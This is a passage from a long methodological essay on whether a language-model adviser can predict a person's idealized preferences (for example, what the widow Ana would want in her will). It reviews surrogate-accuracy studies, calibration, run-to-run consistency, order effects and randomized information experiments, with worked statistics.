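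Abdel Haq and colleagues separated noise from real disagreement by assuming that a person answers at random with probability q and otherwise follows a true preference. When a person answers twice, both answers reflect the true preference with probability (1 − q)², which equals the correlation between the two answers. That correlation was 0.489, so q is about 0.30. After removing this noise, they estimated that on average 80% of people truly prefer one story in a pair and 20% prefer the other. They also estimated, with wide margins of error, that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs.

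GPT-5.4 seems to be good at predicting which lives most Americans would choose, but Ana needs to know whether she belongs to the other 20%. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then also their answers to eight questions about matters such as money, work, risk and altruism. Neither addition improved its predictions much. They write that revealing the preferences of specific individuals "lies beyond what we can establish."

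Predicting choices better did not always mean estimating what people value better. Letting GPT-5.4 reason first improved its predictions of people's choices, but its estimates of how much income people would trade for a longer life or an easier job moved further from the human ones.

### Patients who cannot say what they want

Doctors and families have long had to predict patients' preferences without being able to check them. When a patient is in a coma or has severe dementia, most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes the trio's 2006 review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly about 68%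 of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than the legal next of kin.

Talking about treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy in those studies. *I Wish I Knew* also reports that these conversations may not help much, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study that linked them to a 29% increase in accuracy.

Even high agreement can say little about whether relatives know the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered a stroke and a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. They agreed 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients and 97.5% of the surrogates wanted the drug, so they would have agreed about 95.1% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

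kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) = 0.18

Across four scenarios, the surrogates agreed with the patients 76.5% of the time, but kappa never exceeded 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Shalowitz and colleagues proposed predicting a patient's treatment choices from what similar people want. Their preliminary version was a single rule based on surveys of the American public. It ignored everything about the patient except the prognosis, and predicted that the patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. On a set of relatively easy scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates who had known the patient for years were right 78.4% of the time.

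Shalowitz and colleagues wanted to refine the rule with characteristics such as age, gender and religion. A more personal predictor could also use the patient's letters or messages, which would make it much like Ana's adviser. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates favored using predictors of patients' preferences. The other five said they decided according to the patient's best interests, so a prediction of the patient's choice would not have determined their decision.

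All these accuracy figures come from hypothetical choices. Researchers can't find out what incapacitated patients want, so they ask competent people to imagine a stroke or a coma and compare surrogates' predictions with those people's answers. This is a reasonable proxy in medicine because the surrogate's task is to predict what the patient would choose if competent. But it doesn't show whether a healthy person's choice fits what she would want once she had dementia. The proxy is even weaker for Ana, because full information and reflection might change her present answer about her will.

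### Nothing to calibrate on

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two strategies for drawing valid conclusions from simulated people. In one, the heuristic strategy, researchers show that simulations and humans agree in one setting, then treat them as interchangeable in a related setting where they have no human data. Some researchers want to extend this strategy to past or future attitudes. Trusting Ana's adviser because it predicts her survey answers would extend it further, to an idealized version of Ana who will never exist.

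Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploring ideas, but argue that it cannot rule out systematic bias. For firmer conclusions they recommend statistical calibration, in which researchers question some real people and use their answers to correct the simulations. In its simplest form, the correction for an average is

calibrated average = average prediction for everyone simulated + average of (real answer − prediction) among the people questioned

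Suppose a model predicts that 10,000 widows would leave an average of 30% of their estates to charity. Researchers question 200 of them, chosen at random. The model's average prediction for these 200 is also 30%, but their actual answers average 12%. Subtracting the 18-percentage-point difference from the model's average for all 10,000 gives a corrected estimate of 12%, the same figure the 200 answers give alone. The simulations can still make the estimate more precise if they track differences among the widows. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) stresses that the size of this benefit depends on what researchers want to estimate, and that realistic simulated behavior does not guarantee it.

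Now suppose the 30% was a prediction of what the widows would want if they were fully informed and had reflected at length, and that the true figure is 25%. The correction should be −5 points. Calibrating on the widows' present answers would still subtract 18 points, because it treats the whole effect of idealization as the model's error. The researchers can't calculate the right correction because they don't have the idealized preferences of any widows.

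## Agreement between repeated runs of a simulation

Ana can rerun her adviser even though she can't look up her idealized preference. Suppose she runs it 20 times with the same letters and prompt, and 14 runs recommend a bequest to charity. This establishes only that the model recommends a bequest about 70% of the time given this material, not that there is a 70% chance she would want the bequest on reflection. How much she can learn from that rate depends on why the runs differ and what they have in common.

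### What can change between runs

A language model picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, and a number called the random seed determines those picks. Changing only the seed is the simplest way to repeat a run. Researchers can also change things that shouldn't matter, or things that might matter to someone who was really reflecting.

| What changes between runs | What a stable answer would show |
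|---|---|
| Random seed | The answer does not depend on chance picks of words |
| Wording of the request | The answer does not depend on which of several equivalent phrasings Ana used |
| Order of arguments | What the simulated Ana considers first does not decide where she ends up |
| Starting position | Her initial leaning does not decide where she ends up |
| Length of simulated reflection | More reflection would not change the answer, at least over the lengths tried |
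| Underlying model | The answer is not a quirk of one company's model |

The starting position should vary only where the evidence about the person is unclear. If Ana's letters don't show whether she leans toward charity, researchers can start some runs with an Ana who does and others with an Ana who doesn't. But if they start a run with an Ana who dislikes her children, they have changed the person, and the answer should change too.

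*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, which is stability across seeds, from perturbation stability, which is stability across irrelevant changes to the prompt. A model can have the first without the second. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested language models as judges of which of two answers was better. On one set of questions, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally reliable across repeated runs, scoring 0.979 and 0.978 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But swapping the order of the two answers changed Qwen's verdict in 36.7% of cases and Gemini's in 2.0%.

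Sampling stability is also easy to produce artificially by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. At zero, nearly every run produces the same text. Ana would then get 20 identical recommendations and learn no more from them than from one.

### What repetition measures

Let g be the share for charity that the adviser predicts on one run, and let m be the average over a very large number of runs. If Ana has a single idealized preference V\*, the expected squared error of a run is

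average of (g − V\*)² = (m − V\*)² + average of (g − m)²

The first term on the right is the square of the bias, and the second is the variance. Repeated runs reveal m and the spread around it, so we can use them to estimate the variance but not the bias, which also depends on V\*. Suppose Ana's 20 runs average 33% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The expected squared error is 25 if V\* is 33% and 33² + 25 = 1,114 if V\* is zero, but the runs would look the same in both cases.

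Any mistake that all the runs share is part of the bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models in general. Averaging over more repetitions and more wordings reduces the errors that come from each, but error from the choice of model or temperature remains until researchers vary those too.

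To see how much 20 runs are worth, consider the adviser's errors over many people. If one run gives too high a share for a particular widow, the other runs for her will probably be too high as well. With a correlation of r between the errors of any two runs, n runs carry as much information as

effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For Ana's 20 runs and a correlation of 0.8, this is 20 ÷ 16.2, or about 1.2. Running the adviser a thousand times would hardly help, because, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows, the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

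A correlation of 0.8 means that four-fifths of the variance in the errors is shared by all the runs for a person. Ana's runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the remaining fifth is a variance of 25, and the shared variance would be 100. If she treated the 20 runs as independent, she would calculate that their average is typically off by 5/√20, or 1.1 points. The correct figure is √(100 + 25/20), or about 10 points. This still leaves out any error that the adviser makes equally for everyone, because a constant shift does not affect a correlation.

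The 0.8 is only an assumption. Ana can't calculate r from her own runs, because measuring an error requires the right answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated it for nine language models on 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The correlation is probably higher between runs of a single model.

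Adding other companies' models to Ana's panel is of limited help, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

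### How consistent models are on questions of value

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested models on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. It compared each model's answers across paraphrases of a question, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations. The larger models were at least as consistent as the study's 165 human participants, whereas earlier work had found models fairly inconsistent.

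The average combines very different scores for different topics. On a scale where 0 means no change and 0.46 means a complete reversal, Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. People's answers were also more consistent on some topics than others. Some of the variation may be reasonable, since the related questions on euthanasia covered both whether it is moral and whether it should be legal.

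Current models' answers still vary a good deal. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models questionnaires on broad beliefs and values. On average, a model's answers conflicted with each other 13% of the time and with other models' answers 22% of the time. The rate of conflict within a single model ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. All eight models gave the same answer every time on 53 of the 119 positions. This agreement would be stronger evidence that the answers are correct if the models' errors were independent.

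Rewording the questions made little difference to average scores in that study, but Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found that it can make a large one. They asked 12 models, most of them small, ten questions from international values surveys. For each model and question, they measured the spread of answers over ten seeds and over 30 versions of the instructions, which differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. They then calculated

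noise-to-signal ratio = (spread between seeds + spread between wordings) ÷ spread between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. It somewhat overstates the noise because Nguyen and Ahmad added the two spreads instead of their squares. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 without randomness, so its answer to whether homosexuality is justifiable never changed when the wording stayed the same. Of the other 29 wordings, 25 produced a different answer.

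Ana could calculate a similar ratio by dividing the spread in the adviser's answers across rephrasings of her request by the spread across different people. If the ratio were above 1, rephrasing her request could change the recommendation as much as replacing her letters with another widow's.

These three studies mostly concern the answers models give for themselves or as a generic human, but the adviser has to answer for a particular person. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) come closer to Ana's case in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They described a person's preferences to six models in ordinary language and asked for numerical judgments, such as how much that person would pay for a flight, a hotel or an apartment. They found large, persistent inconsistencies, so a model's judgments could not be reproduced by any single utility function, which assigns one value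 to each option.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) proposes comparing a simulated respondent's variability with that of real people, and counts a persona that is more stable than people as a failure. This criterion makes less sense for an adviser meant to simulate an idealized Ana, since idealization may include removing her inconsistencies.

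### Noise or different paths

Suppose about half of the runs end with a third of Ana's estate going to charity, and the rest end with none of it going to charity. The model may be noisy. In that case, there is one share Ana would settle on, each run misses it by a different amount, and averaging the runs helps estimate it.

But Ana's reflection might be able to end in either place. If she first reads about cheap medicines that save children's lives, she might come to think of herself as someone who can save strangers, and later treat the cost of her daughter's care as one claim among several. If she reads about the care first, she might come to think of the money as already her daughter's, and of the medicines as someone else's responsibility. She learns the same facts either way, but "full information and long reflection" does not specify the order in which she learns them, so V\*(Ana, I)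 would have no single value. Averaging the runs would give about a sixth, which she would not want on either path.

An experiment can help to separate the two explanations. Researchers collect the arguments that bear on Ana's will, put them in ten different orders, and run the adviser with 20 seeds for each order. Seeds alone will make the ten averages differ somewhat, so the researchers subtract that part:

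variance due to order = variance of the order averages − (variance between seeds ÷ runs per order)

Suppose runs with the same order have a standard deviation of 10 points. The ten averages, each taken over 20 runs, should then have a standard deviation of about 10/√20, or 2.2 points, even if order makes no difference. If their standard deviation is 2 points, there is no sign of path-dependence. If it is 12 points, the variance due to order is 144 − 5 = 139, a standard deviation of 11.8 points.

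Both parts of the calculation need repeated runs because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, one run per condition is not enough to measure noise. The correction also matters for yes-or-no answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calculates that with 100 runs per wording, a perfectly stable model that answers yes half the time would still show a standard deviation of 5 points between wordings.

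*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) compared the effect of argument order with ordinary variation between runs, using models that judged legal disputes after other models had argued each side. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed GPT-5.1's decision in 17.2% of trials. As a baseline, the researchers ran the judges without arguments, and GPT-5.1 gave its more common decision 93% of the time. They concluded that in almost all cases order mattered substantially more than ordinary instability. For GPT-5.1 the gap is modest, though, because two runs of a judge that is 93% consistent would disagree up to 13% of the time (2 × 0.93 × 0.07). A better baseline would repeat the trials with the arguments in their original order, since arguments on both sides may make a judge less consistent.

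A clear order effect might arise because the model gives more weight to whatever comes first or last, so it would not show that Ana has several idealized preferences. *ABHBench* (2026) found no significant order effects on moral choices in most of the models it tested, but it did find them in about 9% of scenarios for OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini. Researchers can partly check for this bias by repeating the experiment for other people. A position bias should shift most people's results in the same direction, whereas path-dependence should be stronger in people who are torn.

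The simulation may also be reproducing a human weakness. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that order affects people's moral judgments too. An idealization procedure might be meant to remove that influence, in which case an order effect would mean that the model had failed to idealize Ana.

Some of the spread between seeds reflects different lines of thought rather than noise, because a chance word early in a long simulated reflection can change the path it takes. To separate these sources of variation, researchers can save a finished reflection and regenerate only the final recommendation several times. Any differences between those recommendations come from the last step, while differences between whole reflections may come from their paths.

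If order, seed and starting position don't affect the result, Ana might have a single idealized preference, or the model might be unable to represent the different ways she could change. The second possibility should be taken seriously because simulated groups can reach the same position wherever they start.

A simulation's verdict may also depend on how long the model reasons. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared instant answers with answers after extended reasoning in five model families. The verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini and in up to 9% for the other families, and the ethical framework the model cited changed more often than the verdict. Each comparison used the majority of only three runs, so chance may explain some of the changes. When the verdict stays the same after more reasoning, it may be a stable conclusion, or the model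 may have used the extra text to justify its first answer.

### Checking answers that nobody can verify

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents tests for models whose answers people cannot verify. The tests use questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are. For example, the probability that Argentina wins the World Cup cannot be higher than the probability that it survives the group stage. If a model's forecasts break this rule, at least one is wrong, although the test does not show which.

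GPT-4's forecasts for paraphrases of the same question differed by more than 20 percentage points in 12.5% of cases. Asking the identical question repeatedly showed that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of these cases. GPT-4's forecasts also strongly violated a rule of conditional probability in 58.8% of tests of that rule. These results are for models from 2023, but newer models fail similar tests on values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compared models' preferences across series of statements in which each statement should have been more attractive than the last, and found current models less coherent than earlier work had claimed.

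If Ana has one idealized preference, a run that recommends a share of one third and a run that recommends zero cannot both be right. If she has several, reporting either figure as the only answer is a mistake. So in either case, the disagreement counts against an adviser that confidently names one share, but not against one that reports the whole range.

The best evidence that consistency indicates accuracy comes from forecasting. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models on questions about events that had since happened. Forecasters with fewer consistency violations tended to be more accurate, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. Measuring this correlation required knowing the outcomes, so nobody can measure the corresponding one for idealized preferences. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted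 its answers to make them consistent. It did better on the checks it was optimized for, but not on other checks, and its forecasts became no more accurate.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found the same thing with moral judgments. They trained a small Google model to write better arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, with the model itself judging their quality. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. But it sided with the narrator about as often (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training), and its accuracy at picking the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

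Even without training, putting four arbitrary examples in the original model's prompt cut the reversals to 4.3%. The model then sided with the narrator slightly more often, at 48.8%. A developer could probably make Ana's adviser more consistent in the same way without making it any better at predicting what she would want.

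## Randomized information experiments

Unlike rerunning Ana's adviser, an experiment can show how real people change when they learn something, at least for a few facts at a time. Researchers give accurate information to a randomly chosen half of a group and then compare what the two halves want. Giving people some of the facts is a partial idealization, like Ana's month of reading about charities.

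### The design

Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 retired parents and randomly assign half of them to read a page of accurate facts about what cheap medicines achieve in poor countries. The other half read a page of the same length about gardening. Everyone then says whether they would leave anything to charity. In the medicine group, 60% say yes, compared with 40% in the gardening group.

Because chance decided who read which page, the two groups should be alike in age, wealth, generosity and everything else, apart from small accidents. The difference of 20 percentage points therefore estimates the average effect of the facts. For person i, let Yᵢ(1) be the answer after reading the facts and Yᵢ(0) the answer without them, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Then

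average effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0) = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

Chance differences between the groups give this estimate a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000 + 0.4 × 0.6/1,000), or 2.2 points, so the true average effect probably lies between about 16 and 24 points.

Yᵢ(1) is also V\*(i, I) when the idealization procedure I is reading one page. The experiment therefore provides real answers from people who have gone through such a procedure, though a very modest one.

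*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) gives advice on handling the pitfalls of this design. It covers how to measure people's beliefs and how they update them, as well as their choices. If the page about medicines had made no difference, measuring beliefs would help researchers tell whether people had learned the facts and not cared, or had never taken them in. Another problem is experimenter demand, where participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Someone who has just read a page about saving children's lives can easily guess which answer about charity the researchers want.

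### Registering the adviser's prediction

To test a simulated adviser, the researchers give it material about each participant before the experiment starts. They ask it to predict the person's answer with and without the facts, and they average the predictions. They then post the result in a public registry with the prompt, model version and scoring rule, so they can't try several prompts afterwards and report the one that fit. Because nobody has run the experiment yet, the answers can't have leaked into the model's training data.

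Suppose the adviser predicts that 45% will say yes without the facts and 57% with them, an effect of 12 points. The score is the distance from the observed effect:

error = |predicted effect − observed effect| = |12 − 20| = 8 points

That number should be compared with the errors of simpler forecasters. A forecaster who always predicts no effect would be off by 20 points here, and one who always predicts the average effect of similar past experiments, say 6 points, would be off by 14. The adviser beats both, but it would have to keep doing so over many experiments before anyone should trust it.

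An adviser can predict the answers well and the effect badly, or the reverse. Suppose the actual results were 40% in one group and 60% in the other. An adviser that predicted 20% and 40% would be 20 points too low for both groups but exactly right about the effect. An adviser that predicted 50% for both would be off by only 10 points for each group but would predict no effect.

### How much a few facts change what people want

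In an online survey completed by about 3,700 Americans, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015, *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*) gave one group extensive information about inequality. People in this group entered their household income and saw where it ranked and what they would have earned if everyone had shared equally in economic growth since 1980. They also saw a chart in which growth was slower when top tax rates were low, and learned that only the largest 0.1% of estates paid the estate tax.

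| Opinion | Share without the information | Change with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10.4 points |
| Taxes on millionaires should rise | 74.0% | +5.0 points |
| The minimum wage should rise | 69.0% | +3.3 points |
| The estate tax should rise | 17.1% | +35.7 points |

The information made people more worried about inequality but hardly changed which policies they wanted, except for the estate tax. It did not significantly raise support for food stamps either. People knew very little about the estate tax. When Kuziemko and colleagues later asked an uninformed group what share of people who die are subject to it, only 12% chose the right answer from seven options, slightly fewer than expected from guessing. But ignorance alone does not explain the large effect on views of the estate tax. Kuziemko and colleagues cite another experiment that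 corrected very inaccurate beliefs about welfare spending without changing people's preferences about welfare. An adviser who knows that Ana is unaware of a fact must therefore still predict whether it would matter to her.

Support for the tax depended heavily on how the researchers presented the fact. The original slide showed a mansion and said the tax could help level the playing field. In a follow-up with 1,777 new participants, some saw this slide without the rest of the material and others read four dry sentences. Among people who saw neither, 21% supported raising the tax. Support was 28.9 points higher with the slide and 10.9 points higher with the sentences. But the share who knew how few estates pay the tax rose more with the sentences (37.5 points) than with the slide (31.6 points).

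Most of the slide's effect therefore probably came from something other than the number. Whether that part of the effect belongs in an idealized preference depends on the idealization procedure. Brandt and Railton both want the idealized person to take in the facts vividly, and a picture of a mansion is more vivid than "0.1%". But a photograph of a family selling its farm to pay the tax would be just as vivid and might have pushed people the other way, so anyone who counts vividness has to decide which facts to illustrate.

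Even among people who read the dry sentences, only about half picked the right answer moments later (12.0% + 37.5% = 49.5%). The experiment therefore measures the effect of showing people a fact, which is smaller than the effect of knowing it. If the sentences changed minds only by teaching the number, the average effect on those who learned it was 10.9 ÷ 0.375, or 29 points. This calculation is crude because a person who revises their guess from 40% of estates to 1% has learned a lot but still counts as wrong. The same calculation for the slide gives 91 points, which is hard to believe because a fifth of people already supported a higher tax.

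Kuziemko and colleagues also tested whether the change lasted. They invited 1,039 people to retake the survey after a month, and 145 did. Among those 145, the effect on support for the estate tax had fallen from 33.7 points to 19.5. The paper's introduction describes the effect as "virtually unchanged," which is stronger than the data support. The later estimate has a standard error of 9.1 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37 points.

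The effect of the information may fade because people forget the fact, in which case their first answer is the better guide to what they want when informed. It may also fade because they think the fact over and decide it matters less than it first seemed, in which case their later answer is the better guide. Asking the factual question again along with the policy question would help distinguish these explanations.

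Experimenter demand is harder to rule out. Kuziemko and colleagues cited research that women are more likely to give the answer a researcher wants, then compared the effects on women and men and found little difference. They also asked people whether they would petition a senator to raise the estate tax, which takes more commitment than ticking a box. The information raised the share who said they would by 6.5 percentage points, a fifth of its effect on stated support. Dropout was also uneven. 20% of the people assigned to the information dropped out, compared with 9% of the others, so the groups who finished may have differed somewhat. But the follow-up with the shorter slides had almost no gap in dropout and still found large effects.

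*Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (Gilens, 2001) had already found that specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid, changed Americans' political judgments. Measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture this effect. A well-read person can lack a fact that would change her mind, so the adviser can't infer from Ana's many books that her present views are close to those she would hold if she were informed.

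These experiments mostly recorded opinions, which participants could change without consequence. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, tested choices with real stakes. Their participants chose between incandescent light bulbs and efficient fluorescent ones at a series of prices. A random group then received information about energy costs, and everyone chose again. Participants were initially willing to pay $2.90 more for a fluorescent bulb than for an incandescent, and the information raised the average amount they would pay for a fluorescent bulb by $2.30. At market prices, the fluorescent bulbs' share of purchases rose by about 12 percentage points.

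A fluorescent bulb saved about $40 over its lifetime, but many people kept choosing incandescents after they had seen the figures, and some consumers dislike fluorescent bulbs. An adviser that predicted a person would pay up to $40 more for a fluorescent bulb once she knew about the savings would have been far off.

Allcott and Taubinsky infer what is good for consumers from these choices by assuming that the information was a "pure nudge", meaning that it informed everyone who had been uninformed, drew their full attention to energy costs and had no other effect. If so, the change in what people would pay equals the size of their earlier mistake. Allcott and Taubinsky call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. Treating an informed answer as a step toward an idealized preference requires a similar assumption, and the mansion on the estate tax slide shows how it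 can fail.

Allcott and Taubinsky gave information to shoppers at a large home improvement store. It had no statistically significant effect on what they bought, and an increase of much more than 5 points was unlikely. The store may have already informed the shoppers in the comparison group, or people may find it harder to concentrate in a busy aisle. Ana might likewise react to a fact differently in a survey than in a lawyer's office, so a prediction of how information would affect her has to specify where and how she gets it.

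### How well language models predict the effects

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues tried to use language models to forecast the results of experiments. Li and Ji's *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) summarizes comparisons between such simulations and human experiments up to 2026. In those comparisons, simulations often predicted the direction of an effect, and some ranked effects correctly, but they exaggerated the size of the effects.

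Li and Ji then tested whether simulations that are good at imitating people's answers are also good at predicting how an intervention changes those answers, a question that bears directly on Ana's adviser. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 messages about climate change or none. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees people got planted by doing a tedious task. Li and Ji had three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulate every participant from a short profile, and compared the models with two ordinary regressions fitted to human data.

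| | Typical error in a person's answer | Typical error in an average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The models imitated answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors about effects were twice as large. Some error was unavoidable because Li and Ji scored each message separately in each country, with only about 80 people in each group. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the observed effect in each group would have a standard error of about 4 points. The regressions may therefore have been close to the best possible score, which makes the models' extra error look worse.

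To make the simulations more lifelike, Li and Ji added the real answers of six similar people to each prompt. The models then imitated individuals better, but their errors in predicting effects grew in eight of nine cases. Claude's error for tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt made the models first infer the person's values and then reason from values to beliefs to behavior. It reduced the errors in predicting effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, without consistently making the answers more realistic. A developer who picked the prompt that best reproduced people's present answers would have picked the one that predicted effects worse. Across countries, the accuracy of the models' answers correlated only 0.10 with the accuracy of their predicted effects.

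One cause seems to be that models connect attitudes and behavior too tightly. The correlation between tree planting and belief in climate change was 0.11 among the human participants, 0.39 among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini, and 0.75 with the values prompt. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite, the model's predictions of attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but its predictions of tree planting followed no clear pattern. Ana's adviser could likewise correctly predict that facts about medicines would impress her, but wrongly infer from this that she would change her will.

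The three models were small, companies have since replaced them, and all the messages were about climate change, so current models may do better on other subjects. Still, the result undermines the argument that an adviser good at predicting Ana's survey answers must also be good at predicting how she would change.

*Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) proposes using a model's predictions in a real experiment. The model predicts how participants would respond with and without a treatment, and these predictions make the estimate of the average effect more precise. The method allows for imprecise or biased predictions. Researchers could use it to score an adviser against a more precise estimate, with fewer participants.

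### From the average to one person

*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) points out an advantage of simulated people, which is that researchers can observe the same one both with and without a treatment. The effect on simulated person i is just the difference between two runs,

τᵢ = g(1; xᵢ) − g(0; xᵢ)

where g is the model's answer, xᵢ describes the person, and 1 and 0 stand for with and without the facts. Ana's adviser can produce such a number for her in seconds. But there is no real number to compare it with, because researchers can't observe the real Ana both ways, any more than they can a patient in a drug trial.

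We can learn little about who changes from the average effect. In the example with 2,000 retired parents, support for a bequest was 40% without the facts and 60% with them. The facts may have persuaded 20% of people and left everyone else's view unchanged, or they may have moved some people away from charity and a larger number toward it. Each person belongs to one of four types, and all the rows below fit the results exactly.

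| Yes either way | Facts change no to yes | Facts change yes to no | No either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

To see that these are the limits, let r be the share whom the facts turn against a bequest. The share they turn toward one must then be 0.20 + r, so that the difference comes out at 20 points. Only people who would say yes without the facts can turn against a bequest, so r can't exceed 0.40. The share who switch toward charity therefore lies between 20% and 60%. In general, if p₀ is support without the facts and p₁ is support with them,

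max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share who switch toward support ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

A larger sample would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty does not come from sampling.

The result is even weaker for Ana, who would say no without the facts. People like her make up 60% of the group, and between 20% and 60% of the group would switch from no to yes. So the chance that a randomly chosen person like her would switch is between about 33% and 100%. For a neighbor who would say yes without the facts, the chance that the facts would turn them against a bequest is between 0% and 100%. The adviser could predict the average effect perfectly in every experiment and still be wrong about which people change their answers.

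Researchers can narrow the range by looking at smaller groups. If support among widows with a disabled child rose from 10% to 90%, between 80% and 90% of them would switch, and a prediction that Ana would switch would be well supported. Effects that large are rare, however. Researchers can also assume that the facts never reduce anyone's support, which makes the share who switch exactly 20%. But a page about medicines might annoy some readers, and the information about inequality that Kuziemko and colleagues provided lowered trust in government, which could turn people against government programs.

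The light bulb experiment suggests asking everyone the same question before and after one group receives the facts. This shows who changed their answer, but some people would have changed it anyway, as Park and colleagues' participants often did after two weeks. The comparison group shows how many people would have switched without the facts, though not which ones.

Researchers can check predictions about individuals by comparing the adviser's predicted answer for each person in the informed group with the answer that person gives after reading the facts. But if the information changes few people's minds, as happened with the minimum wage, an adviser can ignore the facts, repeat everyone's old answer, and usually be right. A fair test has to measure whether the adviser beats that strategy, particularly among people who changed their answer.

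### From a few facts to all of them

Even a perfect record in such experiments would show only that the adviser can predict what people want after reading a page or two. The adviser claims to know what Ana would want with full information, and what people want after a page or two might be a poor guide to that for several reasons.

Someone has to choose which facts participants see. Kuziemko and colleagues picked information they expected to change people's preferences, because they wanted to find out whether any information could. They acknowledge that their figures for what people would have earned ignore any trade-off between equality and growth. A selection like this can mislead people even if every fact in it is true. Including only the "relevant" facts would not help if a relevant fact is one that would affect the idealized preference, since nobody knows which facts those are. Researchers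 could instead build a large pool of facts with contributions from charities, care workers, inheritance lawyers and parents, and give each participant a random selection. The results would then depend less on any one person's choices, though they would still depend on who contributed to the pool.

The effect of some facts can depend on which other facts a person learns. Suppose facts about medicines raise the average share left to charity by 8 percentage points, and facts about the cost of long-term care lower it by 5. Adding the effects gives +3. But people who learn both might lower the share by 6 points, because once they know what care costs, they no longer think of the money as theirs to give away. The interaction is then −6 − 3 = −9 points, which is larger in magnitude than either effect alone.

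To detect an interaction between two sets of facts, researchers need four groups: one that gets neither set, one that gets both, and one for each set alone. Estimating the interaction as precisely as a single effect takes about four times as many participants. With 20 facts there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, so no experiment could test them all.

Kuziemko and colleagues found a hint of such an interaction. They had people draw up a monthly budget for a poor family, which made them more concerned about poverty but had little effect on the policies they supported. In another experiment they added facts about what the minimum wage and food stamps provide, and support for both policies rose. The facts might have raised support just as much without the budget exercise, so the two experiments don't establish an interaction.

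The effect of the order of the facts is easier to test. Half the participants, chosen at random, can learn about medicines before care, and the other half can learn about care first. A difference between the two groups' answers would be evidence of path-dependence in real people, not only in simulations. Equal averages would be some evidence against path-dependence but would not rule it out, because the order could move some people's answers up and others' down by the same amount.

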